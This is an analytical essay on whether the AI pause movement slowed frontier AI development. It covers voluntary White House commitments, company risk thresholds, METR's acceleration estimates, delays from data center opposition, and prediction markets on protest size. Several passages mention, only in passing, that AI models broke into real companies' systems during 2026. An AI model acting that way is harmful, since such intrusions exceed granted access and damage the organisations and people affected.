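National security explains the withdrawal much better than protest does. Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, and the administration had shown little sympathy for a pause. The timing also makes protest a less likely cause, because the movement's largest wave of sign-ups came three months after the withdrawal.

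The White House Accord of September 29, 2026, is harder to attribute to the movement. It is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

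The Accord came three weeks after Coxon's resignation and followed a summer in which AI models had broken into real companies' systems. AI company employees and chief executives had also called for a slower pace. Protests that month were small, with about two dozen people gathering in San Francisco on September 17. If PauseAI, Stop AI and ControlAI had never existed, the break-ins and the resignation could still have happened, and the White House would have had much the same reasons to act.

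The movement has a better claim to have slowed frontier AI if it is credited with the ideas that insiders absorbed years earlier. Hubinger, who publicly supported Coxon, worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had spent two decades arguing that advanced AI could kill everyone, and many safety researchers at the big companies entered the field because of such arguments. But MIRI was then a research institute that did not campaign for a halt, so its influence on insiders is not evidence that marches work.

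So far the Accord requires companies to inspect their own work and give auditors access. It would slow frontier AI only if an auditor's finding led a company to postpone a model, and the auditors have not started.

### Whether company limits hold

Companies have also promised to watch for danger signs in their own research. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause.

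Outsiders thought Anthropic was slow to recognize that it had crossed its own risk thresholds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined the company's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation of Anthropic, concluded in early November that the company had also passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Because the company that sets a limit also decides when it applies, the limit can take effect months late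 without anyone openly breaking a promise.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit that outsiders could check more easily, based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Under the proposal, as described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This closely resembles PauseAI's demand for a pause that ends when a condition is met, though Pachocki would leave the decision to the companies. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that publishing OpenAI's figures would help competitors, but that shared safety measures were urgent enough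 to justify it.

A limit on pretraining loss would leave a large gap because it would not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Companies that reached the limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning or use the time to find better training methods. Kaplan wants to work on shared measures, but no company has yet announced a limit of this kind.

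### Progress in 2026

Most measurements suggest that frontier AI progress sped up in 2026, which is evidence that the movement had not slowed it a great deal. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The assessment estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative view that help from AI caused about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

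The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. Including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check it.

OpenAI's models show an even sharper change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) uses the company's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

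Both accelerations may have ordinary explanations. LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Another user, nostalgebraist, notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. On this view, Anthropic got the same one-time boost later. That would mean AI is contributing less to AI research than METR thinks, but not that protest had slowed anyone down.

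A speed-up does not prove that the movement had no effect, because progress might have been even faster without it. Losing one month of progress in a year would lower the annual rate by about 8 percent. The measurements are consistent with anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, so they are too imprecise to detect a difference that small. They do rule out the movement having brought frontier development close to a stop.

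### How much data center capacity opponents have blocked

Opponents of data centers have stopped a lot of planned construction, but estimates differ widely. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) give figures for projects that local opposition blocked or delayed. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts only cancellations after sustained opposition. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports a lower count by the research firm Relae.

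| Period in 2026 | Projects | Planned investment | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed | Data Center Watch |
| April to June | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed | TechSpot |
| July to September | 16 | $64 billion | Canceled | McLaren |
| July to September | Not given | About $130 billion | Canceled | Heatmap |
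| January to September | Not given | At least $260 billion | Canceled | Heatmap |

The $260 billion doesn't show that opponents have stopped about a third of the boom, even though the largest technology companies expect to spend more than $800 billion on data centers and AI this year. Developers would have spent the $260 billion over several years, and many of those projects might never have gone ahead, because developers propose far more than they build. Thomas (2026) reports in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* that nine states have 158.6 gigawatts (GW) of planned capacity, 41 percent of the total. That implies nearly 390 GW of planned capacity nationally, about six times what the research firm SemiAnalysis expects developers to add in 2028.

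Counting only delays to likely projects gives a much smaller number. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) cites SemiAnalysis's September estimate that local restrictions covered roughly 20 GW but delayed only 1.5 GW. Most of the other projects had legal protection or would not need the relevant permit until the restriction had expired. Tom's Hardware reported that by October the firm's estimate had risen to 2.3 GW delayed out of about 21 GW covered. That estimate excludes a freeze on state permits in Texas.

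SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to investors and has publicly defended its optimism about construction, so it has some incentive to find that restrictions do little. But it checked individual projects, which makes its estimate more useful here than a dollar total.

Some reported datacenter delays have nothing to do with protest. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) trace a widely repeated claim about canceled or delayed capacity to a Bloomberg article about dependence on Chinese electrical parts.

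### From lost capacity to lost time

Computing capacity is growing so fast that losing some of it costs surprisingly little time. If the installed total grows g-fold each year and opponents remove a share f of it, developers reach any given total later by

delay in months = 12 × ln(1 ÷ (1 − f)) ÷ ln(g).

Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the installed total grows at the same rate, losing 10 percent of it would set it back by about 1.4 months, and losing 30 percent by about 4.7 months.

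Opponents block only new data centers. If total computing power grows 2.5-fold in a year, 60 percent of the year-end total was added that year, so blocking a tenth of the new capacity lowers that total by 6 percent. The next table applies this calculation to SemiAnalysis's forecasts for the United States, assuming that the blocked sites would have held typical new chips and that nobody builds a replacement elsewhere.

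| Capacity missing at the end of the year | Share of the year's additions | Share of the total | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 of 38 GW in 2027 | 6% | 4% | 0.5 months |
| 7.5 of 62.2 GW in 2028 | 12% | 7% | 1 month |
| 30 of 62.2 GW in 2028 | 48% | 29% | 4.5 months |

The first row uses SemiAnalysis's October estimate and gives a delay of about two weeks. The delay is unlikely to be much longer in 2027, because developers are already building about three-quarters of that year's capacity in the 20 biggest states.

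The 2028 rows depend on what new state governments do. Before the November elections, Barkin and colleagues calculated that about 30 GW of 2028 capacity was in states where a candidate for governor wanted a pause. The last row shows the result if every such candidate won and every project in those states missed 2028, so it is close to an upper limit. The middle row shows the result if a quarter of the 30 GW is late.

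Texas matters most because it accounts for almost 30 percent of the capacity that SemiAnalysis expects in 2028. Governor Greg Abbott began holding up grid approvals in August 2026 and froze some state permits in September. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship in November, wants a moratorium until the legislature passes new protections. The legislature's regular session runs from January 12 to May 31, 2027. Barkin and colleagues estimate that the permit freeze would last about eight months if it continued through the session, and nearly a year if it lasted until new rules took effect. But Hinojosa has promised a pause rather than a ban, and delayed projects would still add the missing capacity when they opened.

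### What could make the delay smaller

When a town rejects a data center, developers may build elsewhere. Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1* argues that the money moves rather than disappears. Iceotope sells cooling equipment to data centers, so it has an interest in this being true, but it probably is true of many projects. If developers replaced half of the missing 30 GW on time, in other states or abroad, the delay would fall from 4.5 months to about 2.

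Chips could also become scarcer than places to put them. Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, expect developers to add more than 50 GW of data center capacity worldwide in 2027, and think memory and processor chips may become the main constraint in 2027 and 2028. In that case, a company that lost one site could install the same chips at another, so blocking the site would barely delay it.

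Better algorithms reduce the delay further. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year. Because computing power is also growing 2.5-fold a year, effective computing power grows 15-fold. Losing 10 percent of the hardware would then delay progress by about two weeks instead of 1.4 months, and losing 30 percent would delay it by 1.6 months instead of 4.7. The half-month delay in 2027 would shrink to about five days.

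These lower figures assume that a shortage of computing power does not slow the search for better algorithms. It probably would, because researchers need computers to test their ideas, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The delay in 2027 is therefore likely to be between five days and two weeks. It could be even shorter at the leading companies, which can outbid other customers for capacity.

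The pause movement did not cause most of this delay. *Community Backlash to AI Data Centers Is Growing Across the U.S.* (Shah, 2026) reports that opponents of data centers held 142 protests in 42 states on July 18, 2026 alone. The main pause event, a week earlier, was a single march of hundreds of people in San Francisco. If pause groups caused 5 percent of the opposition to data centers, their share of a two-week delay would be less than a day.

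### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei has proposed waiting before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which could have a larger effect. If all progress stopped during the wait, the delay would be two to three months, or four to six times the two-week delay from blocked data centers. If installed computing grows 2.5-fold a year, that is equivalent to losing 14 to 20 percent of it. The delay could recur with each new generation of models.

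Progress would continue during each wait, since researchers could keep working with older models and the company could prepare its next training run. If work continued at half speed, each wait would delay progress by 30 to 45 days. The total delay would also depend on what counts as a "much stronger" model, because a company could release several small improvements and never trigger the wait.

Congress has not passed a law to slow frontier AI. If it does, pause groups will share any credit with the insiders who asked for a slower pace, and public alarm over break-ins by AI models will also have contributed.

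### How pressure could speed AI up

People sometimes hurry to do what they expect a government to forbid. Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael found that landowners in North Carolina cut their pine trees earlier when endangered woodpeckers lived nearby, apparently because the birds' arrival would have restricted logging. AI developers have a similar incentive. Exemptions for applications that are already complete, like New York's, reward companies that file early. A company that expected a ban on training could start its largest run sooner. There is no good evidence yet that fear of a pause has caused either kind of rush.

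Pressure could also make companies more secretive, which would make any limit harder to enforce. Anthropic had METR withhold evidence in November, but its stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers, not fear of protesters. In the data center industry, pressure seems to have reduced secrecy. Barkin and colleagues report that Amazon's cloud division and Google have begun to drop the nondisclosure agreements that kept their projects secret from residents.

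Warnings about AI can also attract people to the technology. In February 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been partly teasing a critic, but DeepMind's founders did meet their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. This acceleration happened years before the pause movement existed. The same effect is probably much weaker today, because investors already know that AI is powerful.

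Companies may also catch up quickly after a delay. If gw is right about OpenAI, the company made little progress in pretraining for two years, then made up much of the lost progress within months using ideas and chips it had accumulated. A pause on training that did not limit chip production could end the same way. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the world's stock of AI computing would increase by 58 percent during a six-month pause, and the first models trained afterward could be correspondingly larger. Safety researchers would still get six months, but frontier AI might end up less than six months behind where it would have been.

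## Putting probabilities on growth and success

A forecast of the pause movement's growth that people can check needs a threshold, a deadline, a source for crowd counts, and a rule for counting protests that make more than one demand. A prediction that the movement "will take off" can't be proved wrong, because it leaves open how large the movement must become and by when.

### Questions that someone can settle

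The source for the count matters most when a crowd is close to the threshold. Mills put PauseAI UK's November 2026 rally at around 1,000 people, but Haberler's *Londra'da yüzlerce eylemci yapay zeka düzenlemesi için Downing Sokağı'na yürüdü* (2026), a Turkish news report, mentioned only hundreds. A bet on whether 1,000 people would come could have resolved yes or no, depending on which outlet the question named.

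People who write such questions often settle these points after betting has begun. On Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, one question about American protests had a threshold of 10 million people across many places. Its creator ruled that a published estimate of 8 to 10 million would be enough. Another Manifold question was whether at least three people would hold an anti-AI hunger strike in 2026. In June its creator added that all three had to join the same strike. The three hunger strikers of September 2025 fasted in two cities, so they might not have counted under that rule.

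A question about protest size also needs a rule for whether to add up crowds in different places. Opponents of data centers held 142 protests across the United States on July 18, 2026. An average of 71 people at each would have brought the total above 10,000.

Mixed demands are harder to deal with. A participant in the joint London march of February 2026 wrote in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* that the march was mostly about disliking billionaire technology executives, despite its stated purpose. News reports may not settle what a march demanded. Haberler wrote that the November marchers wanted stricter AI regulation, although PauseAI UK had called the march to demand a treaty halting frontier training.

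One workable rule is to classify a protest by the main demand its organizers publish beforehand. The November rally would count as a protest for a pause. The March Against the Machines two weeks later would not, even though some marchers carried placards reading "Stop AI before it stops us", because Pull the Plug asked for regulation and democratic oversight.

Influence is harder to judge than turnout. In *Joseph Miller's quick takes*, Miller polled Effective Altruism Forum readers to settle a bet on whether protests for a pause had been good for the world. The poll measured their beliefs rather than what the protests had achieved.

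### "Against AI" or "for a pause"

Small changes in a forecasting question's wording can greatly change its probability. In December 2025, bettors on Manifold's *Will a protest attracting 100,000 participants against AGI development occur before 2030?* put the chance at 20 percent. Manifold's *We will see a 100k person anti-AI protest before 2030* has the same threshold and deadline but covers any "anti-AI" protest, and someone had bet against it at 42 percent.

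A commenter on the "anti-AI" question pointed out that it was unclear whether a march against President Trump would count if one complaint was about a deepfake, or whether a protest by car workers against robots would. The commenter also warned that organizers sometimes claim three times the real attendance. The AGI question accepts organizers' statements as evidence, so a crowd of 34,000 could conceivably be counted as 100,000.

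Manifold's *Major protest against automation/AI dev. by 2028?* required 500,000 people, five times as many, and had an earlier deadline, yet traders gave it a 71 percent chance in August 2025. It covered any demonstration against automation, and its creator would also accept a smaller crowd if it was massive for its country. The looser wording explains some of the difference, and careless betting probably explains some too.

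In August 2025, bettors in a Manifold market on the dominant theme(s) of the first AI protest to involve 100,000 or more people gave job losses a 45 percent chance and human extinction 5 percent. Multiplying that 5 percent by the 42 percent above gives about a 2 percent chance of a 100,000-person protest mainly about extinction before 2030. People might also march against AGI to protect their jobs, which is one reason the AGI question could reasonably have a higher probability.

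None of these questions is specifically about a pause. A better one would be whether, by the end of 2027, at least 10,000 people will attend a march in one city whose main published demand is a halt to frontier AI, according to the police or a major newspaper. A crowd of 1,000 would have to double every four months to reach that size in time, which is at the fast end of the estimated growth rates. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe in 2027, and a 75 percent chance that one would lead to such a march that year. If the chance of a march without a catastrophe is 3 percent, the total is 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.03, or about 10 percent. If the question were about protests "against AI" and let organizers add up crowds across a country, the data center protests of July 2026 might already have passed the threshold.

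### Existing forecasts

The table gives the latest available prices. Most are old, and none of the prices for protests reflects the September 2026 surge in sign-ups.

| Event and deadline | Platform | Date of price | Traders | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people protest against AGI before 2025 | Manifold | November 2024 | 17 | 13% |
| 10,000 protest against AI in a Western country by the end of 2025 | Manifold | December 2025 | 8 | 11% |
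| 100,000 protest against AGI before 2030 | Manifold | December 2025 | 10 | 20% |
| 500,000 protest against automation or AI by 2028 | Manifold | August 2025 | 23 | 71% |
| A leading lab pauses AI work for safety before 2027 | Kalshi | June 2026 | Not given | 10–13% |
| A US law halts new AI data centers somewhere before 2027 | Polymarket | May 2026 | 260 by June | 93% |

Manifold's *Large anti-AI protest in a Western country by EOY2025?* resolved no. Its price of 11 percent was almost certainly too high, because only about two weeks remained and nobody seems to have announced a march of that size. No known protest would have satisfied Manifold's *Will a protest attracting 1000 participants against AGI development occur before 2025?* either. But if both prices had been right, the chance of neither protest happening would still have been 77 percent, so these results are weak evidence about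 the bettors' skill.

Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet real money, defines a lab pause loosely. It would pay out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind paused training or research on any model for safety reasons. A company that suspended one small experiment could qualify. A similar Manifold question requires an announcement that gives safety as the primary reason, but it also counts a delayed product release. A company could meet either standard without being influenced by protests.

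Polymarket, another real-money exchange, has a question titled *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?* that requires a bill to become law. New York's moratorium may not count because Governor Hochul imposed it by executive order. A bettor who correctly predicted a statewide moratorium could therefore still be waiting to see whether she signs the legislature's bill.

Metaculus' *When will concern about artificial intelligence go mainstream in the United States?* (2023) collects forecasts without betting. In July 2025, its 73 forecasters had a median date of April 26, 2026, and the middle half of their combined forecast ran from July 2025 to October 2027. By everyday standards the forecast was good, because AI was an important issue in the November 2026 elections. But "mainstream" can mean many things, and most of the concern in those elections was about data centers.

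### Thin markets

A market price is informative when many people have money at stake and correct each other's mistakes. By December 2025, total trading on Manifold's 100,000-person AGI question was 253 units of play money, about a quarter of the 1,000 units Manifold offers each new user.

Prices in such markets can also go stale. The 500,000-person question had exactly the same price and trading volume in September 2025 as in August. The AGI question was at 19 percent in April 2025 and 20 percent eight months later. The prices may have been stable because nobody was paying attention.

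Real-money markets on AI pauses have the same problem. In early June 2026, ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* showed Kalshi's price at 10 percent, with $4 traded in the previous day and about $5,000 in total. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* showed 13 percent at about the same time. Kalshi also bars the labs' employees from trading on the question, so the people most likely to know about a pause cannot move the price.

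Most bettors are more interested in subjects other than AI protest movements. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that sports made up 81 percent of Kalshi's monthly volume. Long deadlines also discourage bettors. Someone who was certain in December 2025 that no 100,000-person march would happen could bet 80 units to get back 100 in 2030, a return of less than 6 percent a year. Bettors can usually make a profit more quickly elsewhere, so they have little reason to correct a price that is too high.

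### How well people forecast protest elsewhere

The best-documented attempt to forecast protests is EMBERS, a computer system funded by the American intelligence agencies' research arm. From November 2012 it sent daily alerts about civil unrest in ten Latin American countries. Each alert gave a date, a city, the group expected to protest, its reason and a probability (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014, *'Beating the news' with EMBERS*). Analysts at another organization compared the alerts with newspaper reports of protests.

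*EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports the results after three years. About 87 percent of alerts matched a real event, and the system caught 79 percent of the events on the analysts' list. On average, alerts came 9.8 days before the newspaper report. The scoring was fairly generous, since an alert could match an event up to seven days from the predicted date, and a wrong city usually lowered the score without ruling out a match. In ordinary months, a simple model that assumed protests would continue at the rate of the previous three months did about as well.

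EMBERS depended heavily on organizers announcing their plans. During Brazil's mass protests of June 2013, which began over bus fares, about 68 percent of its alerts came from a program that searched news and social media for protest announcements. The system missed the start of the protests but forecast their later growth. In March 2015 it missed a sudden rise in Brazilian protests, partly because its software had trouble reading dates in Portuguese.

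A more recent system had only modest success even one day ahead. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti (2026), in *From Seasonality to Semantics*, used news reports and seasonal patterns to forecast roadblocks in Bolivia. Given one day with a roadblock and one without, their best model would rate the first as riskier about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its average squared error was 0.220, compared with 0.24 for always forecasting the long-run frequency of roadblocks, about 40 percent.

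Forecasts for years ahead cannot rely on announcements. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues developed a model that distinguished countries about to become unstable from stable ones two years ahead with over 80 percent accuracy. Because instability is rare, most of such a model's warnings could still be false. If instability began in 2 percent of cases and the model classified 80 percent of each kind correctly, then out of 1,000 cases it would identify 16 of the 20 in which instability began and raise 196 false alarms. Later researchers found that the model became less accurate over time.

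Peaceful uprisings have been even harder to forecast than civil wars. *Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?* (Chenoweth and Ulfelder, 2015) compared models based on several theories of protest. The model based on political opportunity did best, but all had mixed results for 2011 and 2012, the years around the Arab Spring.

The pause movement fits this pattern. Before the November 2026 rally, Miller predicted that it would be the largest AI safety demonstration ever "by a substantial margin", and it apparently was. He knew the date and roughly how many people had signed up with his group. Such information would not have helped anyone in 2025 predict Coxon's resignation.

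Errors in the estimated growth rate also compound. Estimates of the doubling time for London protests range from about four to fourteen months. The faster rate would produce a crowd 28 percent larger than the slower rate after two months, and 86 times as large after three years.

### Reworking the critic's estimate

The critic who disputed Miller's growth figures also estimated the chance that an AI catastrophe would bring out his million marchers and lead the government to negotiate a global pause. The critic multiplied a 0.5 chance that protests keep doubling every seven months, a 0.1 chance of a large enough trigger event, and a 0.1 chance that the government acts:

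0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 0.5 percent.

This calculation works only if each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. Miller replied that a government would be much more likely to act after a catastrophe, and he put the chance of one at 0.3. A catastrophe would also bring in recruits, which would make continued growth more likely. The warnings of September 2026 also brought in recruits, on a small scale.

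The next table uses a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe by early 2029, halfway between the two estimates. The probability that growth continues is 70 percent if there is a catastrophe and 45 percent if there is not, which gives a weighted average of 50 percent, the critic's figure. The chances that the government opens negotiations are guesses. The 30 percent in the first row takes into account that a million people marched against the Iraq war and failed to stop it, but also that the AI protesters' warning would just have come true.

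| Catastrophe | Growth continues | Probability of this case | Chance the government acts | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 14% | 30% | 4.20% |
| Yes | No | 6% | 20% | 1.20% |
| No | Yes | 36% | 2% | 0.72% |
| No | No | 44% | 1% | 0.44% |

The total is about 6.6 percent. The first row is the critic's scenario, and its probability of 4.2 percent is about eight times the critic's estimate. The largest part of this increase comes from tripling the chance that the government acts.

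To find out which factor matters most, each can vary over a plausible range while the others stay fixed.

| Factor | Range | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Government acts after a catastrophe, if growth continued | 10% to 50%, with the chance without growth changing in proportion | 3.0% to 10.2% |
| Catastrophe by early 2029 | 10% to 30% | 4.0% to 9.1% |
| Growth continues | Impossible to certain | 4.8% to 7.6% |

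The government's response has the most effect on the chance of negotiations, and growth has the least. Going from no growth to certain growth would raise that chance by only 2.8 percentage points, which is the movement's counterfactual influence under these assumptions. A grant that raised the probability of continued growth by ten percentage points would therefore raise the chance of negotiations by about 0.3 points.

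This ranking assumes that a government might well act after a catastrophe even if the movement had stopped growing. If it would never act in that case, the total without growth would fall to 0.8 percent, and growth would become the most important factor. Supporters and critics of PauseAI UK therefore need to discuss what ministers would do after a disaster without a large movement pressing them, which they could learn more about from past disasters than from the size of rallies.

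Governments can also act without pressure from a movement. In early July 2026, just after Anthropic's two withdrawn models became available again, the Orrery market *US Government removes public access to another major AI model in 2026?* was trading at 44 percent. But blocking access to a model is much easier than negotiating a global halt.

Opening negotiations is also only a first step. If one in ten such negotiations produced a working halt, the 6.6 percent would fall to about 0.7 percent. An old price, probably from 2025, listed beside Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* gave a 5 percent chance that an international pause on large training runs would be in effect at the start of 2028. That figure covers every route to a pause, including routes unrelated to Britain, and it may be as unreliable as other thinly traded prices.

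### Indicators for 2027

How much an observation should change a forecast depends on how much more likely the observation is if the forecast is right than if it is wrong. Suppose a rally of 3,300 people is three times as likely if the seven-month doubling continues as if it does not. A forecaster who gave continued doubling a 50 percent chance should raise that to 75 percent after seeing such a rally. The thresholds below are rough, but setting them in advance prevents people from choosing ones that suit the result.

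| Indicator | Estimate it affects | Raises it | Lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent count at a November rally for a pause | Continued growth | 3,300 or more | Under 1,800 |
| Regular PauseAI UK volunteers, about 20 in early 2026 | Continued growth | 150 or more | Under 50 |
| Marchers who tell a survey that a pause is their main demand | Growth of the pause movement rather than AI opposition | More than half | Less than a quarter |
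| Serious accidents involving AI | Catastrophe by early 2029 | Deaths, or the loss of a power grid or payment system | A year without a serious incident |
| Positions of party leaders and committee chairs | Government action | One endorses a conditional halt | They endorse only testing or pacing |
| Votes on AI bills in Congress | Government action in the United States | Support from both parties | Votes along party lines |
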